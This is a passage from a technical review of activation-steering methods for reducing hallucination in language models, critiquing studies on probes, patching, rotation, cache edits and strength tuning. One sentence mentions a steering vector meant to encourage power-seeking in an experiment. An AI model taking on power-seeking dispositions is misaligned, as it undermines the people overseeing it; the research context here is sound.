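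Basu and colleagues scored responses by looking for keywords, which exaggerated the gap between the probe and the answers. A refined version of their scoring raised the share of urgent cases flagged from 45% to 73%. They also appear to have built and tested the vector on the same 144 cases, which would bias the results in favour of steering.

### Commitment to a wrong trajectory

Akarlar suggests that fixed edits fail because the model undoes them. In preliminary tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, probes detected hallucination with about 80% accuracy. When Akarlar removed the corresponding direction from the residual stream during generation, the model still hallucinated, and later layers rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. Adding a vector along the direction didn't reliably change the output. The paper gives no further figures for these tests.

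Akarlar explains this with *attractors*, states to which a system returns after a small disturbance, like a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. In this account, correct and hallucinated continuations have separate basins, and the first sampled token can decide which one the model enters. A probe can detect which basin the state is in, but pushing the state along the probe's direction may not move it into the other basin.

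To test this, Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two right and two hallucinated completions. Asked for the capital of Myanmar, for instance, it sometimes wrote Naypyidaw and sometimes Yangon. Akarlar then took a right and a hallucinated run of the same prompt and copied the hidden state at one layer and token from one into the other, a technique called *activation patching*. There were 24 trials per layer in each direction:

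| Patch | Success at the best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated state into a right run | 87.5% became hallucinated | 68.5% |
| Right state into a hallucinated run | 33.3% became right | 16.0% |

Resampling without a patch produced a right answer 10.4% of the time, and patching in a state from a right answer to a different prompt did so 12.5% of the time. Corrective patching seems to beat both controls, though its 33.3% success rate comes from the best of 28 layers.

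The asymmetry is harder to interpret. Since resampling so rarely gave a correct answer, the model may already have been very likely to hallucinate on these prompts, and almost any disturbance might have made a correct run go wrong. Akarlar did not control for this, for example by patching a correct run with a state from another correct run.

The evidence that correction requires patching several successive tokens is also weak. Patching four successive tokens at layer 20 corrected 33.3% of runs, compared with 12.5% for one token, but the same single-token patch corrected 20.8% and 29.2% in two other sweeps. A simpler explanation for the difficulty is that the patch comes after the model has sampled its first token. If that token begins "Yangon", it stays in the text, where later attention heads can still read it.

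### Detecting with hidden states, correcting through tokens

In *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) score hidden states without editing them. They compress the final hidden state to 128 numbers and train a *probabilistic circuit*, a model that computes exact probability densities, on 250 factual and 250 hallucinated examples. The anomaly score S is the negative logarithm of the density, so states unlike the factual examples score high.

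When the score is high enough, the method considers the eight most probable next tokens. For each one, it computes the hidden state that would follow and then selects the token with the highest value of

log P(token) − β S(next state)

where β is between 0 and 1 and grows with the current anomaly score. Suppose that two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, their next states score 3 and 1, and β is 0.5. The values are −2.01 and −1.70, so the method picks the less probable token.

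Detection worked well on three question sets, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 across four models, but less well on TruthfulQA, where AUROCs were 0.66 to 0.81. With the correction, the joint score for truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA rose from 50% to 78% in Qwen3-4B and stayed at 50% in Llama-3.2-1B.

The results from Nielsen and colleagues support intervening selectively more than they support the paper's claim that choosing tokens is safer than editing hidden states. When applied to every token, their token-choosing method damaged 53.7% of the answers that had been correct. SADI, a steering method that adapts its vector to the input, damaged the same share. When the anomaly score controlled when each method acted, their method protected 79.3% of correct answers and SADI protected 78.6%.

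The starting score is 50% because the researchers balanced the test between factual and hallucinated examples. In one printed example, the original answer to "Who was Henry VIII's second wife?" is "PARIS", which looks more like an answer to another question than the model's own mistake. If many examples are like this, part of the improvement comes from letting the model give its own answer.

They also compared the method with retrieval, which added three passages to the prompt. On TriviaQA, retrieval got 46.5% of answers exactly right, compared with 29.0% for token choice. One would expect this if the model lacked some of the facts, since choosing among its own likely tokens can't supply them. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, token choice scored 57.0%, and the two versions of retrieval scored 36.5% and 32.3%. However, the retrieval system searched passages collected for TriviaQA,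 which were unlikely to address TruthfulQA's misconceptions.

### Steering that did change answers

The clearest success involves information in the prompt. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models a list pairing six nouns with six action words, followed by 256 tokens of distracting text, and asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. The pairs were random, so the model couldn't answer from memory. A probe read the action from the hidden state, and if it disagreed with the model's answer, the researchers applied

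h' = h + 0.5 |h| (m_b − m_a) / |m_b − m_a|

where m_a is the average state for the action the model was about to name and m_b is the average for the one the probe read. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average and by 43 in Pythia-1.4B. The edit also broke between 3% and 36% of the right answers, depending on the model. Random directions of the same length repaired 2% to 18% of errors.

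In a follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) caution that reading the right answer from a hidden state does not prove that the model discarded it. With two options, knowing that the model is wrong is enough to identify the right answer. With more options, the right answer may be a close second in the model's own scores. On errors late in training, they found no advantage in reading the final hidden state rather than those scores. Some successful edits may therefore have changed answers where the right option already scored almost as high as the model's choice.

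Several differences could explain why this worked and Liu's edits did not. Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the hidden state from one specific answer toward another, whereas Liu's vectors pointed toward correct answers in general. A specific push was possible because the task had only six possible answers, each with its own average state, but an open question has no fixed list of answers. Ravulapalli's model also had to produce only one token, while Liu's wrote out a chain of reasoning in which a new error could appear after the edit.

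Adapting the edit to the current hidden state seems to help, since Liu's nonlinear network did better than the fixed vectors, but where the edit is applied also matters. Ravulapalli and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model. In a replication with a fixed location, the edit repaired at most 18.9% of errors in four small models outside the Pythia family. Even steering toward the known right answer repaired no more than 37.8%.

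Steering's measured success also depends on whether the test credits refusals. Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward "unknown" on factual questions. Refusals rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors that varied between samples, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors the model repeated consistently. The edit rarely produced a right answer, even when the model had given one in another sample. No experiment varied the task, model, type of edit and measure one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

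### A causal test

A researcher can test a direction on held-out questions before relying on it. Besides counting right answers, it helps to record the margin

log P(right answer) − log P(the model's original wrong answer)

for each question that the model got wrong. The margin can reveal an effect too small to change the answer.

The first check is to push the hidden states in both directions along the reference direction. If the direction controls truthfulness, one push should raise the margin and the opposite push should lower it. If both lower it, the edit is probably just disturbing the model. If one push lowers the margin and the other has no effect, the model may need the direction to answer correctly, but pushing along it may not fix wrong answers.

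Random directions of equal length are again the basic control. In the triage experiment, a random direction at a strength of 1 corrected seven misses and lost seven correct flags, about the same as the real vector. Steering toward the known right answer, as Ravulapalli and colleagues did, is a useful positive control. If that fails, the edit is in the wrong place, and a better probe won't help.

The researcher should also try several strengths. One good result could be luck, so a gain that rises steadily with strength is better evidence if random directions don't match it. Basu and colleagues' vector had a net gain of 0 cases at strength 1, 10 cases at strength 5 and 15 cases at strength 10, whereas a random direction had a net loss of 6 cases at strength 5.

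Finally, the researcher should check whether the edit persists in later layers. Basu and colleagues clamped 20 internal features associated with urgent cases, and no answers changed. They suggest that later layers compensated, but did not measure this directly. A researcher can measure it by training a probe at each later layer on unedited runs, then comparing the probe's readings with and without the edit over the next few tokens. Both runs must receive the same text, because different text would change the hidden states even without the edit. If the shift soon disappears, later layers are undoing the edit, and repeating it at more layers or tokens may help. If the shift persists but the margin stays the same, the later layers probably aren't using that direction to choose the answer.

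## Choosing the edit, the layer and the token positions

When a direction influences the answer, a researcher still has to decide how to move the hidden state along it, at which layers and for which tokens. The same vector can help at some layers or token positions and do damage at others.

### Five edits on the same two states

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first measures how truthful the upcoming answer will be, and the second encodes the topic. State A is (−3, 4), which leans toward hallucination, and state B is (3, 4), which is already truthful. Both have length 5. The truthful direction is u = (1, 0), and the average truthful state across many topics is r = (3, 0).

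| Edit | State A, (−3, 4) | State B, (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3u | (0, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Mix halfway toward r | (0, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Remove the component along u | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Rotate halfway toward u | (2.24, 4.47) | (4.47, 2.24) |
| Raise the first number to at least 0 | (0, 4) | (3, 4) |

Addition again overshoots on B, and mixing again weakens the topic. Removal deletes B's truthful lean along with A's false one, which makes A and B identical. Rotation keeps both lengths at 5, but only by changing the topic. The last edit moves A only as far as necessary and leaves B unchanged.

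### Rotation at constant length

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, compute the truthful direction u as a difference of averages, scaled to length one, and turn each hidden state toward it:

h' = |h| × [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) u] / sin θ

Here ĥ is the hidden state scaled to length one, θ is its angle to u, and t is the fraction of that angle by which the edit rotates the state toward u. At t = 1 every state points along u, so only its length still depends on the question. A gate sets t for each token. It rotates states more the further they lean toward hallucination, and leaves those below a threshold unchanged.

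Any partial rotation is equivalent to an addition followed by rescaling. Rotating a state halfway, for instance, is the same as adding a vector as long as the state and then restoring the original length. In the example, adding 5u gives (2, 4) and (8, 4), and rescaling these to length 5 gives the rotated states in the table. Rotation therefore differs from addition in that it preserves a state's length and moves longer states further.

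An edit that lengthens the hidden state could weaken the effect of later layers, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream and that output would be smaller relative to the longer state. The average lengths for true and false answers differed by less than 1% at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which suggests that length carries little information about truth. Preserving length should matter mainly for strong edits, since adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the state lengthens it by only 0.5%.

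These are the TruthfulQA results. The multiple-choice column is the share of questions on which the model ranks the best answer above every false one:

| Model and method | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no steering | 34.2% | 82.3% | 58.6% | 48.2% |
| Inference-time intervention | 37.7% | 89.7% | 45.0% | 40.3% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 36.0% | 84.6% | 58.7% | 49.7% |
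| Spherical Steering | 50.0% | 82.1% | 66.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no steering | 35.9% | 83.7% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| Inference-time intervention | 40.2% | 99.6% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.2% | 99.0% | 68.6% | 68.0% |
| Spherical Steering | 48.7% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 77.8% |

The multiple-choice gains are large. On open answers, rotation made Llama more informative but no more truthful. The prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, so part of that gain probably came from the model answering more often. In Qwen, rotation raised truthfulness by 4.4 points with almost no loss of informativeness. The two additive methods raised Qwen's truthfulness to nearly 100% but made its answers much less informative.

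The table compares a gated rotation with ungated additions. A separate experiment without the gate applied both edits at the same layer of Llama and matched them by how much they reduced the variety of the hidden states. At one matched level, rotation was 8 to 10 points more accurate on multiple choice, so the gate doesn't explain the whole advantage. But in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest rotation setting gave the best single-answer score, 46.2%, while only 11.7% of its open answers were informative. Huang also points out that a rotation that preserves a hidden state's length can still push an unrelated token across a decision boundary.

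### Moving toward a reference text

Most references are averages over many examples, but a reference can also be the hidden states of a single text. *ILRR* (Avrahami and Nachmani, 2026), short for iterative latent representation refinement, uses this kind of reference in diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Avrahami and Nachmani built the method to control sentiment, toxicity and topic, not to reduce hallucination.

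At each step, the method masks the reference text to the same degree as the unfinished text and runs both through the model. At selected layers it then applies

h' = h + α(A(r) − A(h))

where h and r are the states at matching positions and A averages each state with its neighbours. If A covers only one token, this is ordinary mixing. If it covers the whole text, it shifts every token by the same amount, as Fusion Steering does.

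All the steered continuations from LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, were positive in sentiment, compared with 69.4% for the best competing method. Steering with a pool of 20 harmless reference texts also reduced the share of toxic continuations to provocative prompts from 40.9% to 8.0%. Averaging over too few neighbouring tokens made the model copy more of the reference's wording.

We can't tell from these results whether the method would reduce hallucination. Sentiment usually runs through a whole text, so averaging over neighbouring tokens preserves it, but averaging would dilute a date, as in Fusion Steering. The method also depends on a coherent reference. Success on sentiment fell from 97.3% to 61.3% when the researchers shuffled the reference's words, and to 46.7% when its sentiment changed halfway through.

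### Correcting only a shortfall or an excess

BRACS, which Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) introduced in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, works like the last row of the table of edits. It is for models that describe images. At each layer it computes a grounding score, the average match between the current token and the image tokens before the model converts matches into attention weights. The score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers, w · h. If it falls below a floor τ, BRACS applies the shortest edit that restores it:

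h' = h + max(τ − w · h, 0) w / |w|²

With w = (1, 0) and τ = 0, this moves A to (0, 4) and leaves B unchanged. Other methods similarly keep a projection onto a truthful direction above a floor. The formula needs no labelled answers, but the researchers still had to choose the floor and the layers.

The score tracks hallucination. In captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 28% of the object words with the lowest scores named something absent, compared with 9 to 12% of those with higher scores. BRACS reduced the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object from 47.8% to 40.0%, while recall of the objects present fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the share fell from 46.6% to 40.8% and recall rose slightly. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 86.6%. On the hardest set of these questions, which the researchers also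 used to choose the settings, accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 83.7%.

Raising the score doesn't guarantee that the model attends more to the image, because attention weights depend on the scores of image tokens relative to those of text tokens, and the edit changes both. The correction is the shortest possible only if the model computes attention directly from h, but Llama-type models normalise h first. The score also doesn't depend on whether the model attends to the right part of the image. One steered caption correctly mentioned a mouse and a keyboard but put the mouse on the wrong side. BRACS is also less selective than its design suggests. On a sample of 500 questions, it edited an average of 13.5 of the 16 layers it monitored.

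Adaptive activation cancellation trims an excess instead. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, train a probe to detect hallucination and select the 50 numbers in the hidden state with the largest weights toward it. For each, they record a baseline b_j, the 80th percentile over truthful examples. During generation, if the probe's estimated probability of hallucination c exceeds 0.45, they reduce whatever lies above the baseline:

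h'_j = h_j − 0.9c × max(h_j − b_j, 0)

If a number is 5, its baseline is 2 and c is 0.8, the edit removes 2.16 and leaves 2.84.

The evidence that this corrects answers is weak. In Llama 3 8B, multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 29% to 33%, or four more correct answers out of 100. DoLa, which edits word probabilities, raised it by eight points. In the two smaller models accuracy fell by a point each, though the paper discounts these results as close to chance. The abstract says only this method improves "downstream accuracy" in all three models, by which it means how well activations separate true from false examples, not how often the model answers correctly.

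Yocam and colleagues also report that their edits lower the probe's estimate more selectively than inference-time intervention does. But their version of that method subtracts α(h · d)d, where d points toward hallucination and α is between 5 and 30. Setting α = 1 would remove the component of h along d, while α = 5 reverses it and makes it four times as large. If d = (1, 0), for example, the truthful state (3, 4) becomes (−12, 4). The original method adds a constant push toward truth, so this comparison is weak evidence about it.

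### Which layers to edit

Probes often do best near the middle of a network. In the experiments by Yocam and colleagues, the best layer was 6 of 12 in the smallest model, 17 of 32 in Phi-3-mini and 15 of 32 in Llama 3. This narrows the search for a layer to edit, but an edit may not work well at the layer where a probe does best.

The layer experiments with BRACS tested the effect on answers directly. The researchers kept the last edited layer fixed at 27 in LLaVA and varied the first. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, on the hardest object questions:

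| First edited layer | F1 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 82.1 |
| 0 | 59.2 |
| 6 | 77.4 |
| 12 | 83.0 |
| 16 | 81.2 |
| 20 | 79.6 |

Four of the five choices were worse than no steering. But in Qwen-VL-Chat, every starting layer from 0 to 15 gave an F1 between 83.3 and 83.9, compared with 81.9 without steering. An operator therefore can't infer much from one model's good range about how sensitive another model will be to the starting layer.

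The best number of layers also depends on the task. Rotating at three layers of Llama instead of one raised the informativeness of open answers from 62.9% to 92.7% and the joint score from 52.2% to 74.4%. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by less than two points, and adding a fourth layer lowered it from 47.1% to 41.4%. You et al. recommend first trying a weak rotation at each layer with the gate effectively open, so that differences in how often the rotation is applied don't distort the comparison. One can then tune the strength and threshold at the best layers.

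### What later tokens read

How long an edit lasts depends on which tokens it changes. An attention head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* from each token's state. It scores the current token's query against the keys of all tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them. The model first fills the cache while reading the prompt, a stage called *prefill*, then adds an entry at every layer for each token it generates.

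Suppose that an operator edits hidden states between layers 14 and 15. From layer 15 onward, the model computes the edited token's keys and values from the altered state and stores them. The lasting effect then depends on the token positions:

- Editing the last prompt token directly affects the first generated token, because the model predicts that token from this position. Later tokens can still read the altered entry, but it is only one among all the prompt's entries.
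- Editing every prompt token changes the whole stored record of the prompt. Each later token reads that record, so the effect continues without further edits.
- Editing every generated token renews the push at each step and leaves another altered entry each time. After 100 tokens, the cache contains 100 of them, while the prompt's entries remain as they were.

Switching the edit off doesn't erase its effects. Altered keys and values stay in the cache until the operator recomputes it, and any word that the edit changed stays in the text. Editing only a query doesn't alter the keys or values at that layer, but it changes the head's output, which goes into the residual stream and so affects the keys and values at later layers.

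Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, edit the cache once, before the model writes anything. They took 100 photographs and made two versions of each, one showing only the labelled objects and one only the background. The average differences in keys and values gave the vectors for image tokens. For text, they compared the object words of a caption with its other words. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 with different tokens edited:

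| Tokens edited | Captions with an absent object | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 75.3 |
| Last text token | 40.8% | 76.5 |
| All text tokens | 45.2% | 75.6 |
| Last image token | 41.2% | 76.4 |
| All image tokens | 16.8% | 70.3 |
| All image tokens and the last text token | 15.4% | 72.7 |

Editing all the image tokens accounts for nearly the whole reduction in hallucinations. For text, editing one token worked better than editing all of them, possibly because the researchers computed the text vector at the last token. The large reduction came with a lower F1, which combines the share of mentioned objects that are in the image with the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. Since fewer of the mentioned objects were false, the lower F1 means the captions also left out more of what was there.

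The mechanism is less certain than the result. Zhang and colleagues say their key vectors direct attention toward objects, but adding one vector to every image key changes all the image tokens' scores equally for a given query. This can shift attention between the image and the text, but not from one part of the image to another. Any shift within the image must come from the rescaling they apply afterwards or from changed queries. Vectors computed in LLaVA also improved Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy on hard object questions by 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 for Qwen's own vectors. Separately trained models have no obvious reason to represent objects along the same directions, so some of the gain may come from disturbing the model in a way that isn't specific to objects.

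They also argue for editing early because, they say, steering during generation makes errors "snowball". They measure this by the share of hallucinations that follow from an earlier one, but that share can rise even when such errors become rarer. For example, if steering cuts total errors from 100 to 50 and follow-on errors from 40 to 30, the share rises from 40% to 60%.

An experiment with BRACS compared editing the whole hidden state with editing only the queries. On 500 images, LLaVA mentioned an absent object in 47.4% of captions without steering, 45.6% with query edits and 39.6% with hidden-state edits. Jana and colleagues attribute the difference to the cache, because the hidden-state edit also changes the stored keys and values. The cache probably matters, but the hidden-state edit also directly changes the residual stream, which affects the current token's prediction. Isolating the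 cache's effect would require applying the full edit to the current token while storing the keys and values from the unedited state.

The cache also limits the image information a vision-language model can use when it starts to answer. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) explains that the question usually comes after the image, so the stored image keys can't depend on it. Early image tokens can't draw on later ones either. The paper found that attention to the image was focused on relevant regions during prefill and more diffuse while the model was writing. A fixed shift to the cache may strengthen the image's overall influence, but it can't connect the image to a particular question.

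### When steering diverts attention

Steering can make a model ignore its prompt. With a steering vector s added to the query q, the score for a token with key k becomes

(q + λs) · k / √d = q · k / √d + λs · k / √d

where d is the number of entries in the query. Only differences between scores matter, because raising every score equally leaves the attention weights unchanged. Suppose that two tokens score 2 and 0, which gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If steering lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1, the weights become equal, and the head loses much of its focus on the first token.

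Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention in prompts of about 250 tokens. Steering often moved attention from these focus tokens to other tokens. Preventing all changes in attention stopped this shift but also removed most of the steering effect.

Their method, *key-orthogonal projection*, blocks only the shifts from focus tokens to other tokens. For each head, they collect the differences between the keys of the two groups and find the main directions of those differences, the columns of a matrix U. They then remove these directions from the steering vector:

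s' = s − UUᵀs

If the keys differ mainly along (1, 0) and s is (2, 3), the projected vector is (0, 3). It no longer affects the gap along the first axis, but it can still redistribute attention among the focus tokens. The researchers apply the projection to the 20% of heads where the original vector would disturb the gap most relative to its length. These differ from the heads a probe would select. Steering them had a stronger effect than steering probe-like selections but also did more damage, so projecting their vectors worked better than leaving them unsteered.

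The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last row comes from a separate experiment that steered the model to put its responses in quotation marks:

| Test | No steering | Query steering | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, joint score | 46.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
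| Finding a fact in 16,000 tokens | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% |

Projection kept almost all the gain on TruthfulQA and prevented most of the losses elsewhere. The losses without projection are probably larger than a careful operator would see, because the researchers steered every head in every layer and chose the steering strength only for its effect on the target behaviour. The mathematics and science scores are also averages over four steering vectors, only one of which was for truthfulness.

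Diverted attention can itself cause hallucination. In one example, a model steered with a vector meant to encourage power-seeking said that a mathematics problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the prompt stated it. With the projection, the model solved the problem. So far, the method applies only to edits to queries. An edit to the residual stream changes the queries, keys, values and the perceptron's input together, and Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

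## Setting the steering strength

An edit that corrects answers at one strength may do nothing at half that strength and garble the text at double. The simplest approach is to test several values of the strength λ and use the single best value for every token. Adaptive methods instead compute a new strength from the model's current state.

The value of λ means little without the length of the vector it multiplies. Inference-time intervention used λ = 20, counted in standard deviations of a head's output, while contrastive activation addition multiplies a raw difference of averages. Raj makes strengths comparable by dividing the length of the shift by R, the average length of unsteered hidden states at that layer:

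η = |λ| × |v| / R

If v has length 2 and R is 40, then λ = 5 moves every state by a quarter of the typical length.

### Sweeps and loss budgets

To choose a fixed strength, a researcher runs the model at several values of λ on held-out questions. At each value they record the target score and the model's accuracy on unrelated tasks. Suppose that a sweep gives these results:

| λ | Gain in truthfulness | Loss of general accuracy |
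|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 points | 0.4 points |
| 1 | 7 points | 1.2 points |
| 1.5 | 9 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 9 points |

A *loss budget* is the largest fall in general accuracy that the operator will accept. With a budget of 3 points, the best choice is λ = 1, and with 5 points it is λ = 1.5. λ = 2 is never the best choice, because λ = 1.5 gives a larger gain and a smaller loss. The *frontier* is the set of strengths that no other strength beats on both gain and loss.

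The target score can fall at high strengths even if the model's logits change linearly with λ. Suppose the model is choosing between a wrong answer, the right answer and "No comment", with logits of 2, 1 and −2, and each unit of λ adds 0, 1 and 2 to them. After softmax, the right answer's probability rises from 27% without steering to a peak of 58% at λ = 2. By λ = 5 it has fallen to 12%, and "No comment" has 88%. A truthfulness score that credits refusals would rise throughout. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses mathematically how next-token probabilities depend on strength. It describes a range in which tokens of the target concept are still gaining probability while the others lose it, which could help to narrow a sweep.

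In the tests of seven behaviours in four models described earlier, Raj chose the strengths within a budget. Steering each behaviour up and down made 56 cases. The candidate strengths ran from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Three multiple-choice tests measured general ability: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (everyday events). For each test, Raj computed a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of every interval stayed within the budget. Raj then took the acceptable strength with the largest effect on the behaviour and repeated both measurements on new questions:

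| Budget | Cases with a usable strength above zero | Of these, still effective and within budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Most of the failures at 1 point came from the ability tests. The effect on behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, but only 9 stayed within the budget.

The size of the tests explains part of this. On 1,500 questions, an edit that corrects 2% of the answers and breaks another 2% has no net effect, but its confidence interval extends down to about −1 point. A 1-point budget therefore rules out nearly any edit that changes more than 4% of the answers, harmful or not. By the same calculation, a 3-point budget allows an edit to change about 35% of them. Raj acknowledges that the results under the strict budget may reflect wide intervals as well as real damage.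 An operator who wants a 1-point guarantee needs a much larger test.

A budget also protects only the abilities it includes. With the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K mathematics, which the budget did not cover, fell by 10.2 points on average. That test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically significant in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, rose by 6.6%, and tended to rise more with larger η. In Llama 3.1, steering toward hallucination made the model fail to finish its answer on 5 of 24 open prompts, even with room for 4,096 tokens, a problem that no multiple-choice test would have revealed. For reducing hallucination, the budget should also limit lost coverage and the harm rate, which general ability tests don't measure.

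Some researchers set the allowed loss of ability as a proportion of the unsteered score. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steers a model's response to harmful requests. From strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, it chooses the one that gives the most control while retaining at least 80% of the unsteered ability score. A model that starts at 60% could therefore lose up to 12 percentage points. The candidate strengths are so far apart that the best one could easily lie between them.

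### When more strength produces a different behaviour

A sweep tests only a few strengths, so the researcher must assume that the model behaves similarly in between. The usual justification is that a direction represents a property and the distance along it represents the property's intensity, so a larger λ would produce more of the same property. As a counterexample, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four coefficients. One of these tasks was writing in a negative tone. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model toward their own task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task.

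A network can respond this way because its layers are not linear. For example, the expression

max(λ − 2, 0) − 2 max(λ − 3, 0) + max(λ − 4, 0)

is zero up to λ = 2, rises to 1 at λ = 3 and is zero again from λ = 4. A network that computes something similar would respond to medium strengths only, and four such responses at different values of λ would produce four behaviours from one direction. This illustrates how such a vector is possible, though Hewitt's may work differently.

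It is less clear how far this applies to truthful averages. Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them until they made the desired outputs likely without changing the model's other predictions too much. Such a search can find very unusual directions among thousands of dimensions. A difference of averages isn't chosen to change its meaning with length. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to call averages more natural, since an average in a high-dimensional space is also odd, and optimised vectors steer better. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats averages as the model's true concepts. But it doesn't show that an averaged vector will switch tasks as its length changes, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may well behave linearly.

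Averaged vectors show a milder version of the problem. In Raj's open-ended test, steering in either direction along the hallucination vector raised the hallucination rating, so the rating did not track λ even roughly. A large enough disturbance to the hidden states could explain that without any change of meaning. Whatever the cause, a benefit at λ = 1 is weak evidence about the effect of λ = 2. This is a greater risk for adaptive methods than for fixed ones, because adaptive methods may apply any strength within a range, including many that nobody tested separately.

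### Fixed and proportional edits

A fixed strength ignores how truthful a state already is. Let u be the truthful direction, scaled to length one, and suppose that truthful states have an average projection of 5 onto it. A fixed edit might add 3 to every projection, whereas a proportional edit might close half the gap to 5:

| Projection before | After adding 3 | After closing half the gap |
|---|---|---|
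| 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 11 | 6.5 |

The proportional edit is

h' = h + λ(s − u · h)u

where s is the target projection, here 5, and λ is 0.5. Unlike mixing with a whole reference state, it changes the state only along u, so it preserves differences in other directions. It has two drawbacks. It pulls back states that were beyond the average, as in the last row, and it leaves the state that most needed help short of the target. Repeating the edit at later layers would bring that state to 4.25 and then about 4.6, provided that the layers in between did not undo it.

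### Strength from a probe

Cherukuri and Varshney's method, described earlier, sets the strength once per prompt from the distance to a default state. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, recompute it for every token with a probe on each selected attention head:

a' = a + α(1 − p(a) + β)v

Here a is the head's output and p(a) is the probe's estimate of the probability that a is truthful. The constant α sets the overall scale, and β keeps the push above zero even when p(a) is 1. With α = 10 and β = 0.1, a head with p(a) = 0.2 gets a push of 9, and one with p(a) = 0.9 gets a push of 2.

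The method also sorts the true-minus-false differences into clusters and trains a separate probe and vector for each. It adds the pushes from all the clusters together. An experiment on LLaMA-7B separated the two ideas, using TruthfulQA:

| Vectors and strength | Truthful | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| One vector, fixed strength | 29.3% | 27.6% |
| One vector, adaptive strength | 31.3% | 29.7% |
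| Several vectors, fixed strength | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Several vectors, adaptive strength | 58.0% | 42.3% |

Adapting the strength added about 2 points to the joint score in both comparisons, out of a total gain of 19. Steering with one fixed vector accounted for 4.5 points of that gain, and using several vectors added another 12.8.

Wang and colleagues report a 142% improvement for this model, which is the relative rise in truthfulness from 24% to 58%, or 34 percentage points. Human raters found a smaller rise, from 23.4% to 47.9%. Informativeness also fell from about 96% to 73%, judging by the table's joint score, which multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. In larger models, replies such as "I have no comment" became so common that steering helped only when the prompt included worked examples. With those examples, the 65-billion-parameter model's truthfulness rose by 14 points, but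 its joint score rose by only 1.6.

One of the comparisons with other methods must contain a mistake. The strongest competitor has a truthfulness of 29.0% and a joint score of 31.6%, but the joint score is truthfulness multiplied by another share, so it can't be higher than truthfulness alone. The claimed 34% advantage over the best existing method depends on this comparison.

### Strength from uncertainty

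A model's own uncertainty is another possible signal, and it needs no truth probe. Obule (2026), in *Preemptive Hallucination Control in LLMs Using Representation Engineering with Uncertainty Aware Steering*, replaced the fixed strength λ with

λ_t = λ × g(u_t)

where u_t is the uncertainty at token t and g rescales it, with λ_t limited to between 0 and 2λ. One measure of uncertainty was *entropy*, the sum of −p log p over all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. Obule also tried the distance of the hidden state from typical states and a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention. Each measure could multiply the base strength, add to it or set a minimum, for nine rules in all. The rules controlled the last two steered layers, and earlier ones kept a fixed strength.

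These are the results on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions:

| Model | No steering | Fixed strength | Best of nine uncertainty rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31.3% | 43.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.5% | 49.6% | 48.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.4% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
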